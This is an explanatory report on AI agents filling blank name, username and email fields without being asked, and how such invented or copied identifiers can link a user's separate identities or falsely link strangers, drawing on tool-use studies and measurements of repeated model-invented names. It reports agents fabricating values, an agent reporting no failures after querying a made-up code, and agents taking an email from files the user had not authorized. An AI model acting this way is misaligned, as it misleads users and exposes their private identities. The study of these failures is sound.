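# Names and Usernames That AI Agents Invent Unasked, and How They Link Identities

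## What are unrequested identifiers, and what does it mean to link them?

An unrequested identifier is a name, username, email address or similar label that an AI agent enters on a user's behalf, although the user neither supplied it nor asked for it. Agents now publish software, open accounts and complete web forms for people, and many of these tasks include a name field. If the user hasn't given a name, the agent can ask for one, leave the field blank or fill it in. Filling it in is often harmless, but people and search engines use names to match things online to the same owner. A name the user didn't choose can therefore link two parts of their life that they keep separate, or link them to a stranger.

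No study appears to have traced an invented name from the blank field to a harmful link. Researchers have studied what language models do when information is missing, and a much older literature, most of which predates agents, covers matching records and unmasking pseudonyms. Connecting the two requires some terms from each.

### Agents, tool calls and blank fields

"Agent" long had no settled meaning. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) recalls collecting 211 definitions on Twitter and having a language model sort them into 13 groups. Willison's own definition is "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal," where LLM stands for large language model. Some definitions are broader, such as the one in the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, which covers any system that perceives and acts on its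 environment with a degree of autonomy. Willison's is more useful here because a made-up name leaves the conversation and enters the world through a tool.

The model only produces text. *How tool use works*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out. The result goes back into the conversation, where the model reads it and writes its next request. This repeats until the model stops making tool calls.

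Every tool has a schema that lists the fields the tool takes, the type of each, and which ones are required. The weather tool in Anthropic's *Define tools* has a required text field for the location and an optional field for the temperature unit, which must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit". A call to this tool consists of its name and values for those fields.

A fill is any value that an agent puts into a field for which the user gave none. Suppose a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the Opus models are much more likely to notice the gap and ask, while the Sonnet models might ask or might infer a plausible value. The sample call on that page contains two fills, New York as the location and fahrenheit as the unit, because the user had mentioned neither.

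Automatic checks do little about fills. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that guarantees every call fits the schema, so a booking tool expecting a number of passengers receives 2 and never "two". But the setting guarantees only the form of a value, so a text field for an author's name accepts any string, whether the user typed the name or the model made it up.

Many blanks are not in a tool's schema. When an agent uses a tool that runs typed commands or operates a web browser, the name field is in a project's settings file or somebody else's web form, and whoever wrote the tool's schema may never have thought about names.

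### Where the names come from

Suppose a user, Joan Petrie, has two software projects. At work she maintains a program for checking invoices, which she publishes under her own name. In the evenings she writes a program for organizing fan fiction, which she publishes under the pseudonym saltmarsh, and she would rather her colleagues did not know about it. She has an agent prepare each project for release, in separate sessions. The file that describes each project to the public has an author field, and the agent fills it in both times, though Joan never mentioned it.

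An unrequested identifier is a fill that names a person, account, project or agent. New York was a fill but not an identifier in this sense, because it names a place. The agent can get an unrequested identifier from three sources.

An *invented* identifier is one the model makes up, such as "Corin Vasey". A *derived* identifier is one the agent builds or copies from the user's data in the current task. For example, it might find Joan's work email address in her computer's settings and paste it in. A *carried-over* identifier is one that first appeared in another project or session. Some agents can carry identifiers over because they have memory. Anthropic, for instance, lists a tool that stores and retrieves information across conversations. An agent could save a note during the invoice project and use it months later to fill in an author for the fan-fiction project. A carried-over name may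 originally have been invented. The category depends on where the agent got the value this time, which a stranger reading the file can't tell from the string alone.

The label doesn't have to look like a person's name. An agent opening an account might register the username "cvasey_dev", and an agent writing to a log shared by several agents might sign its entries with a callsign such as "Nightjar". A neutral marker, a value that openly means "not supplied", could replace each of these labels: "author not given" for Corin Vasey, "unspecified-user" for the username, and "agent" for Nightjar. In an email field, the marker can be an address at a domain reserved for examples. Someone who reads "Corin Vasey" might go looking for a person of that name, which a neutral marker would prevent.

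### Pseudonyms and linkability

*A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) defines a pseudonym as "an identifier of a subject other than one of the subject's real names". The subject it refers to is called its holder. Real names are mainly those on a birth certificate or other state documents.

By that definition, saltmarsh is clearly a pseudonym. Corin Vasey probably is too, since readers will take the name in an author field to refer to the author, and Pfitzmann and Hansen allow for pseudonyms that other people assign to a user. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper et al., 2013), an Internet Architecture Board document, uses a narrower sense, in which a person assumes the name to avoid revealing their other identities. Joan neither assumed the name nor intended to hide her other identities, so the fill is not a pseudonym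 in this sense, although anyone who comes across it will treat it as one. In everyday use, which is close to both senses, a pseudonym is a name someone uses in place of their legal name, often for only one purpose.

Pfitzmann and Hansen call two items linkable if an attacker can "sufficiently distinguish" whether they are related. The attacker can be any observer, such as a curious colleague or a data broker. Linkability comes in degrees and depends on who is looking and what they already know. Pfitzmann and Hansen consider two messages unlinkable if the probability that the same sender sent both stays close to 1 divided by the number of possible senders.

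If a colleague believes that one of 1,000 developers wrote the fan-fiction program and has no other clue, the probability that it was Joan is 1 in 1,000. That probability rises sharply when the colleague notices the same odd author name in Joan's invoice program. Pfitzmann and Hansen call the change in an observer's knowledge after an observation a delta. If the delta is zero, the observer has learned nothing from the fill about whether the projects belong together. Statisticians who work on record linkage, which means deciding which records refer to the same person, measure the evidence behind such a rise in probability in bits and call it a match weight.

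The size of the jump depends a good deal on how rare the name is. In *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?*, Perito, Castelluccia and colleagues (2011) studied usernames that people had chosen and found that unusual ones mostly point to one person, while many people independently pick the common ones. For names that agents invent, the collision probability (the chance that two independently invented identifiers are the same) also matters, because a name that is rare among people could still be one that models produce again and again.

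Linkability also depends on how widely the holder uses a pseudonym, and Pfitzmann and Hansen distinguish five kinds on that basis.

| Kind of pseudonym | Where the holder uses it | What Joan might do |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Anywhere, as a substitute for the legal name | Be saltmarsh on every site, for every purpose |
| Role | In one role, with any partner | Be saltmarsh on all sites, but only for fan fiction |
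| Relationship | With one partner, in any role | Have one name per site, whatever she does there |
| Role-relationship | In one role with one partner | Write and review under different names on the same site, and use neither name elsewhere |
| Transaction | Once | Take a fresh random name for each release |

Unlinkability is weakest for person pseudonyms and strongest for transaction pseudonyms, with role and relationship pseudonyms in between in no fixed order. European data protection regulators still distinguish person, relationship and transaction pseudonyms, according to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*.

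Pfitzmann and Hansen point out that a pseudonym used only once leaves its holder as anonymous as giving no name at all, provided that neither the name nor its context contains a clue to the holder. So if the agent made up a new random name for each release, the names would not make Joan's releases any easier to link. An invented name can meet this condition if it never appears again, but a derived identifier can't, because an email address is itself a clue to its holder.

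Pfitzmann and Hansen warn that even a role-relationship pseudonym can grow into a person pseudonym if the role covers many sorts of activity. An agent that reuses the name Corin Vasey in the invoice program, the fan-fiction program and then whatever Joan does next causes the same change without Joan deciding on it. Pfitzmann and Hansen use the term "identity management" for choosing which name to use or reuse in which context. They count it as user-controlled only if the user can see where the identity data goes and controls it, but Joan may not even know that the author field exists.

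### Linking records and finding the person

An observer can link two pseudonyms without knowing whose they are. If saltmarsh posts fan fiction and someone using another pseudonym posts recipes, a shared quirk may show that they are the same person without revealing who that is. Pfitzmann and Hansen mention an attacker who uses timing to link all the encrypted messages of a transaction without learning who is conducting it. Cooper et al. distinguish correlation, which combines pieces of information about an individual, from identification, which ties information to a particular individual. Deanonymization means finding the person behind a pseudonym or an anonymous record.

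The gap between the two can be very small, though. Once one record in a linked group has a legal name on it, that name applies to the whole group. Joan publishes her invoice program under her own name, so a single link from it to the fan-fiction program reveals that she is saltmarsh. She cannot easily undo that. If observers forget nothing, as Pfitzmann and Hansen assume, their knowledge of who holds a pseudonym can only grow, unless false information makes it less certain.

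Observers also sometimes link records incorrectly. When an observer concludes that two records share an owner, the link is true if they do and false if they don't. The effect on Joan depends on what the agent wrote.

A true link harms her if the agent enters the name Corin Vasey in both files and a colleague searches for it, finds both projects, and rightly concludes that they have one owner. The same thing happens if the agent copies her work email address into the fan-fiction project even once.

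A false link arises if a real Corin Vasey exists, or if another user's agent has invented the same name for an unrelated project. An observer may then credit saltmarsh's program to a stranger, or the stranger's program to saltmarsh. Cooper et al. call this misattribution. Pfitzmann and Hansen noted that two people can choose the same pseudonym by chance, but thought that the context of each use would usually identify one holder. That is reasonable for a forum with years of posts behind each name, but an author field in a small software project offers much less context. An invented author also fits Pfitzmann and Hansen's description of misinformation fairly well. They use the word for inaccurate information that usually involves no intent to deceive, and remark that it can confuse an attacker but can also cause privacy problems for innocent bystanders who appear in it.

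What the agent writes may also create no link between the projects. It might make up unrelated names for the two, or a name so common that no sensible observer would conclude anything from it. It might also write "author not given" in both. The two files then share a string, but if thousands of other projects contain the same words, the match is almost no evidence that both projects are Joan's. But a marker with peculiar wording that only her agent used would link them as surely as the name Corin Vasey.

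## How often do agents fill blank fields, and why?

How often an agent fills a blank depends heavily on the model and the kind of field. In published tests, models made up missing values in anywhere from 0% to 100% of cases. But most of these tests counted settings, codes and other technical values. None appears to count personal names or usernames separately, and only one counts email addresses, so a rate for the author field in Joan's projects has to be estimated from similar cases.

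### Tests of missing values

In *The Semantic Training Gap*, Chethan (2026) connected the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to 12 tools for querying data from simulated factories. The model got one question per tool in each of six industries, 72 in all. One question was about the most common failures at the bonding station. The station's code in the database was S4, but the tool's field accepted any text, and the model wrote "BOND-1", which didn't exist. The 72 identifiers stood for things like stations, suppliers and failure codes, and the model made up 31 of them, or 43%. The rate was between 33% and 50% in every industry. When Chethan gave the model a list of valid codes and what each one meant, it made up none.

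The user had said which station they meant, so these fields weren't really blank, but the model had to turn the description into a code that nobody had shown it. The remedy also wouldn't work for Joan's author field, because there is no list of valid authors to choose from.

The mistakes were easy to miss. During development, a query for BOND-1 returned nothing, and the agent reported that the station had no failures, although it had the highest failure rate on the line that week. Chethan is inconsistent about how often this happened in the experiment itself. Twenty-seven questions returned empty results. The results table lists these separately from the 31 made-up codes, but the text includes them in the 31.

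Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, tested a case closer to a truly blank field. They took 600 correct runs for each of four models, deleted from each user request the first or last detail that a tool needed, and ran the requests again. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Plus, passed a wrong value in 42% to 59% of runs. When they added distracting details instead of deleting one, the rate was 4% to 21%, so the deletion probably explains most of the errors.

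The researchers concluded that a model missing a detail will often make one up. However, a wrong value may instead be a detail from elsewhere in the request that the model put in the wrong field. Their count covers every kind of parameter, including regions, times and IDs, and all four models are now old.

To test how a wrong value affects the rest of a run, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, stopped agents partway, added a tool call containing a wrong value, and let the agents continue. Task completion fell by 2 to 5 percentage points for three OpenAI models and by 11 to 23 points for six open-weight ones. Because the researchers planted the errors, these figures don't measure how often agents invent values, but they suggest that many agents won't go back and correct a wrong value they have already entered.

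Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, tested newer models on requests that left out a value the tool required. They wrote 174 of these requests for medical-imaging and biomedical tools and gave them to nine open-weight models small enough to run on one workstation. Each model ran once with reasoning on, meaning it wrote out its thinking before acting, and once with reasoning off or at its lowest level.

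Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning had the highest rate, inventing the missing value in 62% of the requests. Two of the smaller models never did so with reasoning on. The nine models together invented a value in 13% of requests with reasoning and 38% without. In up to 27% of cases, models instead filled the gap with a value that the request had given for another purpose, which is closer to deriving an identifier than inventing one.

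The study doesn't show how often the models asked for the missing value. Tzanis and Klontzas marked a response as correct only if the model called the right tool and left the missing field empty, which at most 5.7% of responses did. They marked a response as a failure if the model asked the user a question instead of calling the tool. Here too, most of the invented values across all the requests in the study were technical, mainly settings, file paths and options.

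*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 office tasks in copies of services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Its hallucination category combines made-up names with made-up IDs, timestamps and web addresses, so it doesn't show how often the models invented names alone. Giving the models the documentation for the right service cut the share of runs with such errors by 21 percentage points. Developers could therefore have prevented some of these errors by providing the documentation in advance, but they couldn't provide the name Joan wants on her fan-fiction program that way.

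Companies that sell agents also describe this behavior, but without giving rates. Amazon Bedrock is a service for building agents on models from several companies. According to AWS's *Configure agent to request information from user to increase accuracy* (2026), a Bedrock agent that lacks a parameter will by default use a preset value, or else the "Foundation Model hallucinates to assume the values of the parameter". Developers can turn on a setting that lets the agent ask the user instead. The page is a preview draft for Amazon's European cloud.

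The sample weather call, in which a Claude model filled in New York unasked, is the same kind of documentation. Anthropic adds that the behavior isn't guaranteed and that Sonnet is more likely to ask for the location if the developer prompts it to think first.

### The one count of email addresses

In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents apply for a job for a fictional applicant. The agents were to start from a summary of the applicant's details, which lacked the email address the form required. The address was in other files they could open. Instead, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each guessed an address in all ten of their runs.

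Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, usually completed the application successfully. This required the applicant's real address, so the model had evidently found it in the other files, which makes the address a derived identifier. The address was correct, but in the task's setup, the user hadn't authorized the agent to use those files. In Joan's case, the same behavior could put her work email into the fan-fiction project.

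Cheong and colleagues suspect that the type of field affects whether an agent makes up a value or looks for the real one. Email addresses have a predictable format, so a plausible one is easy to make up. Order numbers and insurance IDs are harder to guess, and agents were more likely to look for them. If that is right, agents should be at least as likely to invent personal names and usernames as email addresses, because almost any string will look right. But the evidence comes from 30 runs on a single form, on a website the researchers had designed to get extra information out of agents.

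The guesses failed because the researchers compared them with the applicant's real address. Many websites check only an address's format and would have accepted the application.

### Required fields and fixed formats

If a tool's schema marks a field as required, a call without that field is invalid. The model can decline to make the call, or it can put something in the field. Some output formats require every field to appear, even those a person filling in the form could skip.

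Experiments show that this pressure can cause models to invent content. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models what people were saying in reply to a social media post. The models could see how many likes and replies the post had but none of the replies themselves, so they could describe the replies only by inventing them. Usman kept the question and the post the same but had models answer in ordinary prose, in JSON (a text format with named fields) that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, or in JSON that required every field and offered no such option.

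| Model | Invented in prose | Invented in JSON with a way out | Invented in JSON with every field required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The format was clearly the cause for GPT-5.5, since nothing else changed. The open-weight models invented answers most of the time even in prose, so the format couldn't raise their rate much. Haiku never invented anything when asked for the strictest format because it wrote a prose explanation every time instead, which software that expects JSON would treat as a crash.

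Usman also tried telling models not to infer what people felt. This worked well when the models answered in prose. When every field was required, it made no difference to four of the six models tested, though each model had only ten trials. Cheong and colleagues similarly gave the agents in their job application test written rules to leave unavailable fields blank, and report that this didn't resolve the guessing.

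Part of Usman's study suggests that this pressure may be weaker for free-text fields, such as names. Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed, and required it to report the customer's mood, complaints and a representative quote. The model had to pick the mood from a fixed list, and it invented one in all 20 trials. The quote was free text, and the model never invented one. It wrote a disclaimer such as "no quote available" instead.

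An author field is usually free text as well, so an agent could write "author not given" there and still satisfy the schema. In an email field, a format check will reject those words. This fits with the guessed addresses in the job application, but it is an inference from a test of moods and quotes. Models may also be unusually careful about inventing customer quotes and much less careful about inventing authors.

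Some models hallucinate less when they are allowed to leave a field blank. *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation* (2025) found that letting diffusion models put "null" in a field substantially reduced hallucination. These models refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it strictly from left to right. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) compared instructions for models whose tools had returned nothing usable, and found that an instruction worked if it named something the model could do instead of answering.

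But the open-weight models in Usman's test rarely used the option to abstain. Usman reran five of them with software that permits only output matching the schema, and made "insufficient evidence" one of the permitted values. In 203 trials, the models never used a permitted option to abstain in any of the three fields that described the replies. They used one 12 times in a field for how controversial the post was, so they could produce it.

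### Forced tool calls

A model can normally ask the user for a missing value. Developers can prevent this by forcing a tool call, which is useful when software needs a structured result every time. Anthropic explains that its system forces the call by writing the start of the model's reply. The model then can't write anything to the user before the call, even if the prompt tells it to, and it also skips its thinking step. If the user hasn't given a required value, the model has to make the call without asking for it.

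The effect on blank fields follows from how the setting works, but none of these studies compared forced and unforced calls on requests with missing values. Anthropic says its tests show that forcing a call shouldn't reduce performance, but that claim is about performance in general and may have little bearing on invented values.

An experiment by Tzanis and Klontzas supports part of the explanation, that models invent more when they don't reason first. Turning reasoning off, or down to its minimum, increased invention in eight of the nine models. The exception was Muse Glimmer 30B, whose reasoning can't be turned off completely.

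Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found an effect in the same direction in a different setting. They gave four agents multi-step tasks and made some of the tools fail. Between 6% and 26% of the runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact, and removing the models' written reasoning raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points. In both studies, the models could still reply in words. A forced call removes that option too, so its effect could be larger, but this is a guess.

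Six new Claude models (Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1) return an error if a developer tries to force a tool call, while Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 still allow it. Those six models choose whether to call a tool, so they can always ask a question first. Developers can still use instructions to push them toward a call. Anthropic's example of a strong push is "Always call a tool first before responding."

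### Examples, error messages and training

Tool descriptions often contain a sample value, which a model might copy when it has no other value to use. Anthropic's weather tool describes its location field as "City and state, e.g. San Francisco, CA". The sample call in the documentation uses New York, so the model there didn't simply copy the example.

Copying may happen elsewhere too. In the study that deleted details from requests, Xiong and colleagues noticed that examples in a tool's documentation could prevent failures when the request lacked information, so they recommend including them. One possible reason is that the model reuses the example's value and it happens to be right, but this is an inference because the researchers didn't count copied values. A copied name would almost always be wrong, and every agent that read the same description could end up using the same one.

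Error messages are another likely cause, though these studies didn't test it. Git, the program that most developers use to record changes to their code, stops with an error if it has no name and email address for the author. The message reads "Please tell me who you are" and gives the commands for setting both. An agent that can run commands could make up a name and address, enter them with those commands and carry on with the task.

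The studies show that agents often act on error messages. Chethan describes a safeguard that rejects "BOND-1" and returns the list of valid stations, and the agent then retries with S4. In tests by Pysklo and colleagues, agents with the right documentation recovered from 55% of errors that arose while running their code.

A request for an identity is different because the message can't list the right answer. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents mostly admitted failure when a tool flatly refused a request, and invented answers more often when it returned partial data. A message that gives every instruction except the name doesn't quite match either case, so an agent could plausibly stop and ask or make something up.

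Training could also teach agents to fill in every field of a form. *SynWeaver* (2026), a method for producing training data for web agents, includes a prompt that has a model fill in website forms. The values, including email addresses and phone numbers, must look like real user input and be "not obviously fake". That makes sense for exploring a website automatically, but an agent trained on the results might learn to put a plausible address in any email field. This is speculation.

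A more general argument is that benchmarks reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess that is unlikely to be right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance, so developers who select and train models for high scores will tend to get models that guess.

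Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60% sure scores better on average by saying that it doesn't know.

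An agent with a blank name field could have an even stronger incentive to guess, because almost any string in an author field will let Joan's release go through, whereas a guess on a quiz earns a point only if it is right. A benchmark that checked only whether the release succeeded would give full marks to an agent that entered "Corin Vasey" and might give none to one that stopped to ask Joan for a name.

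The tests described above don't show how much of the behavior is explained by the way developers score models during training, because none of them changed that scoring. Usman found that Claude Haiku and Opus mostly refused to invent details while Sonnet mostly complied, so resistance didn't follow model size. Usman attributes this to training, but the three models may have differed in many other ways.

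Not all scoring rewards guessing. *UniACE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, gives zero for any invented value. Some agents also ask the user for missing information. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a web agent filling in a feedback form that required a comment the user hadn't supplied. The agent entered the ratings it had, asked the user for the comment, entered the answer word for word and submitted the form.

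## How varied are the names and strings that models invent?

Language models often reuse the names they invent. In one test, 100 requests for a software developer's name all produced "Marcus Chen", while 100 requests for a novel's protagonist produced 55 different names. This repetition can falsely link strangers whose agents invent the same name. Most of the evidence comes from fiction and passwords, though, so it is only indirect evidence of what agents put in form fields.

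### Entropy and collision probability

Shannon entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a model's choice is. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the names, where p is each name's probability. A model that always gives the same name has an entropy of 0 bits. One that chooses evenly among eight names has an entropy of 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. A model that strongly favors some names but sometimes uses hundreds of others can also have an entropy of 3 bits, which means its choices are about as unpredictable as an even choice among eight.

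To estimate the collision probability, the chance that two invented names match, take a list of N names and let c be how often each one occurs:

collision probability = sum of c(c − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

N(N − 1) is the number of ways to draw one name from the list and then another. The sum counts the draws in which the two names match.

In *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name various characters in a novel, 100 times for each character. It named the software developer Marcus Chen all 100 times, so the collision probability, which is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, is 100%.

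Of the 100 spaceship pilots, 31 were called Kira Voss, 19 Kira Vance and 10 Kira Vex. The next two names occurred 5 and 4 times, four names occurred twice each, and 23 occurred once. Two pilots picked at random therefore have a 14% chance of sharing a name. This is the number of ordered pairs with the same name, 930 + 342 + 90 + 20 + 12 + 8 = 1,402, divided by all 9,900 ordered pairs. Kira Voss alone accounts for two-thirds of the matching pairs, and names that occur once add none.

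The same calculations on Voss's other counts show how much the role matters:

| Character | Most common name | Different names | Entropy | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Marcus Chen (100) | 1 | 0 bits | 100% |
| Woman living in York | Eleanor Hartley (50) | 15 | 2.5 bits | 29% |
| Spaceship pilot | Kira Voss (31) | 32 | 3.7 bits | 14% |
| Plumber | Mario Castellano (17) | 46 | 4.8 bits | 5% |
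| Protagonist | Mara Chen (11) | 55 | 5.3 bits | 3% |

Rare names affect entropy more than collision probability, which depends mostly on the most common names. The pilots' names have the same entropy as an even choice among 13 names, but two pilots share a name as often as if they chose evenly among only seven. Collision probability is therefore the more direct measure of how likely two agents are to invent the same name. It is also easier to estimate from 100 answers, because rare names that haven't turned up yet would raise the entropy but hardly change the chance of a match.

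### Repetition in newer models

Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated Voss's test on the models released since. Other tests suggest that some newer models give more varied answers, but that these are still far from random.

*Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, by Smith, used a task closer to filling in a form field. Smith sent five Claude models a total of 37,500 requests for a random male or female first name, to be returned in a JSON field called "name". Sonnet 4.5's names had an entropy of 4.5 bits, equivalent to an even choice among 22 names. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 reached about 6.3 bits, or 79 names. These figures pool both genders and many versions of the prompt, so the variety for any single prompt is usually much lower. When Smith used a simple prompt to ask Opus 4.5 for a random male name 100 times, it answered "Marcus" every time.

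Some names that earlier models favored are less common in later ones. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked nine Claude models for a fictional expert, 30 times each. "Elena Vasquez" appeared in 66% of responses from Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, but in only 6% from Sonnet 4.6 and 10% from Opus 4.7. Brzozowski and Chung interpret the decline as deliberate suppression, but ordinary changes in training could also have caused it. Their table tracks only four names, so other names may have replaced it.

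They also found that favorite names differ between developers. Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" at a peak rate of 93%, while the GPT models' favorite, "Elara Voss", peaked at 23%. Two agents are therefore probably more likely to invent the same name if they run on the same model.

Models tend to invent certain names together. When asked for two experts, the nine Claude models put Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in the same response about 26 times. If they had chosen the names independently, the pair would have appeared about 13 times. The sample is small, but it suggests that a second invented name adds less variety than an independently chosen one would.

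At least one of these names has appeared in real author fields. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a research repository operated by CERN, for papers attributed to two journals that don't exist. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, on 77 of 1,655 records, although the search didn't include that name. Whoever uploaded the papers apparently wanted fake authors, so these names weren't invented unasked. But the records show that a name that models often produce can recur in author fields, much as it does in fiction.

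In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models, including some of the newest, 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. None of the prompts asked for made-up personal names. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.4 different answers per prompt, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.6. The models also tended to give the same answers as one another, and 95% of all answers to "Name a tree" were "oak". In 20 categories with comparable data on people, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers but only 36% of people's first answers.

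The prompt closest to asking for an invented label was "Pick a word", and 372 of the models' 816 answers were "serendipity". Two answers drawn at random would match 21% of the time.

### Where the repeated names come from

In Parikh's test, the models' top answer was the most common word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories, so the models were mostly not repeating whatever is common in the text they learned from.

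Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced some favorites back through training data in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They had four models write 20,000 stories from prompts like "Write a story", and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words. Three of the words were the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and "lighthouse" appeared in about half the stories.

They then counted these words in 2,700 published novels and in the public training data of the model OLMo 3. Training has two main phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents, and in post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people want. The table shows how often each name occurs per million words.

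| Name | Novels | Pre-training fiction | Post-training fiction | Models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |

The names are more common in post-training stories than in novels, but the models use them 11 to 240 times more often than the post-training stories do. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the 11 words, so the models can't simply be imitating the typical story they saw.

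Hamilton and Mimno offer a speculative explanation. Many of the other stories feature copyrighted characters or adult content, and if post-training steers a model away from those, a few harmless stories about lighthouse keepers could have an outsized influence. Nobody has tested this, but one pattern in the data fits it. The 11 words appear in 3% of the stories from supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates sample answers, but in 8% and 11% of those from the later stages, where it learns which answers people or scoring rules prefer.

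Parikh's evidence points to the earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning. One version of OLMo gave the answer most popular among the 105 models 23% of the time before post-training, 54% after supervised fine-tuning, and 57% at the end. It never picked "serendipity" before post-training, but did so 14% of the time after fine-tuning and 2% at the end. Even before post-training, the model tended to rank the popular answers highest, so fine-tuning may mostly concentrate its choices on answers it already favored. Parikh tested one-word answers, and Hamilton and Mimno counted words in stories, so it is unclear which stage makes a model settle on Elias or Marcus Chen.

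Names can also spread from one model to another, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. Brzozowski and Chung describe earlier work in which the name Elena Rodriguez kept turning up in models trained on five unrelated subjects. Claude Sonnet had generated the training text and used that name in all five.

### Why banning names moves the repetition

Banning a model's favorite names leaves its other preferences in place. If Sonnet 4.5 could no longer call a pilot Kira Voss and chose among its other names in the same proportions as before, Kira Vance would become the most common name, at 28% of pilots. The collision probability would fall only from 14% to 10%.

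Parikh also found little variety in models' second choices. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard. Asking for something unusual doesn't add much variety either. In an earlier round with 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" produced durian 44% of the time.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured what happens when models get a list of banned names. They collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models, under eight naming strategies. With no restrictions, the collision probability averaged 7.3% across models, but it was 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Some of the models' favorite names were far more common in the stories than among real people. In the French stories, 16.6% of the characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of babies in the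 French register.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues then banned each model's 20 most common names. Collisions on names that had already been common fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but collisions on other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4% because the models began repeating those instead. Gemma, for instance, used "Hemlock" 44 times. They call this the balloon effect, since squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another.

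The ban still reduced the total from 7.3% to 1.6%, so only part of the repetition shifted to other names. It also made the names stranger. In the English stories, the share of characters with a first name found in US records fell from 52% to 20%. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters before the ban, but it named 78 of them Zorvath when given the list of banned names.

Vaguer instructions worked less well. Telling models to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference. When Smith asked for any name from any culture in history, chosen as if all were equally likely, variety increased overall but fell for Sonnet 4.5, which then chose "Amara" for 48% of the women.

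Reasoning doesn't seem to make models' answers more varied either. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared four model families with and without reasoning and found that it didn't reduce repetition. In Parikh's test, 22 of 25 models gave more conventional answers when they reasoned. Reasoning did, however, make models less likely to invent missing values in the tests by Tzanis and Klontzas.

### Keeping count of the names

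Mozo Quesada and colleagues got much better results with a method they call speculative naming. Its strictest version works as follows:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders where the names should go.
2. It proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each set.
3. Ordinary software scores every name by how common it was in the model's unrestricted stories or has become in the current run, whichever is higher.
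4. The software picks the most probable set in which every name scores below 2%. If there is none, it picks the set with the lowest total score.
5. It inserts the names into the story and updates the count.

This cut the average collision probability from 7.3% to 0.4%, but most of the improvement didn't depend on counting. When the software ignored the scores and drew one of the five sets at random, according to the model's stated probabilities, the average still fell to 0.8%. Unlike a fixed list, counting also catches new favorites as they emerge.

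The method uses about 3.3 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) as ordinary story writing. The 0.4% is low partly because the method's names included surnames much more often. For first names alone, the figure was 1.0%. Even a low collision probability produces many matches in a large collection. At 0.4%, 1,000 names would contain about 2,000 matching pairs.

When agents fill in author fields, a count kept by one user's agent wouldn't include names invented by other people's agents, so preventing different users' agents from inventing the same name would require a shared count. Drawing at random from several suggestions would avoid that requirement, but nobody appears to have tested it on form fields.

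### Random-looking strings

Models can repeat random-looking strings as well as names. The most direct test is in *Vibe Password Generation*, a 2026 report from the security company Irregular, which asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. One 16-character string came up 18 times, three others came up twice each, and 26 came up once each. The collision probability is (306 + 6) ÷ 2,450, or 12.7%, close to that of the spaceship pilots.

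A truly random password of that length would have about 98 bits of entropy. Irregular estimated 27 bits for Claude's, based on how often each character occurred in each position. This is probably too high, because it treats the positions separately and ignores how one character predicts the next. Raising the temperature setting makes unlikely choices more common, but at the highest value available for Claude, the most common string still came up twice in ten tries.

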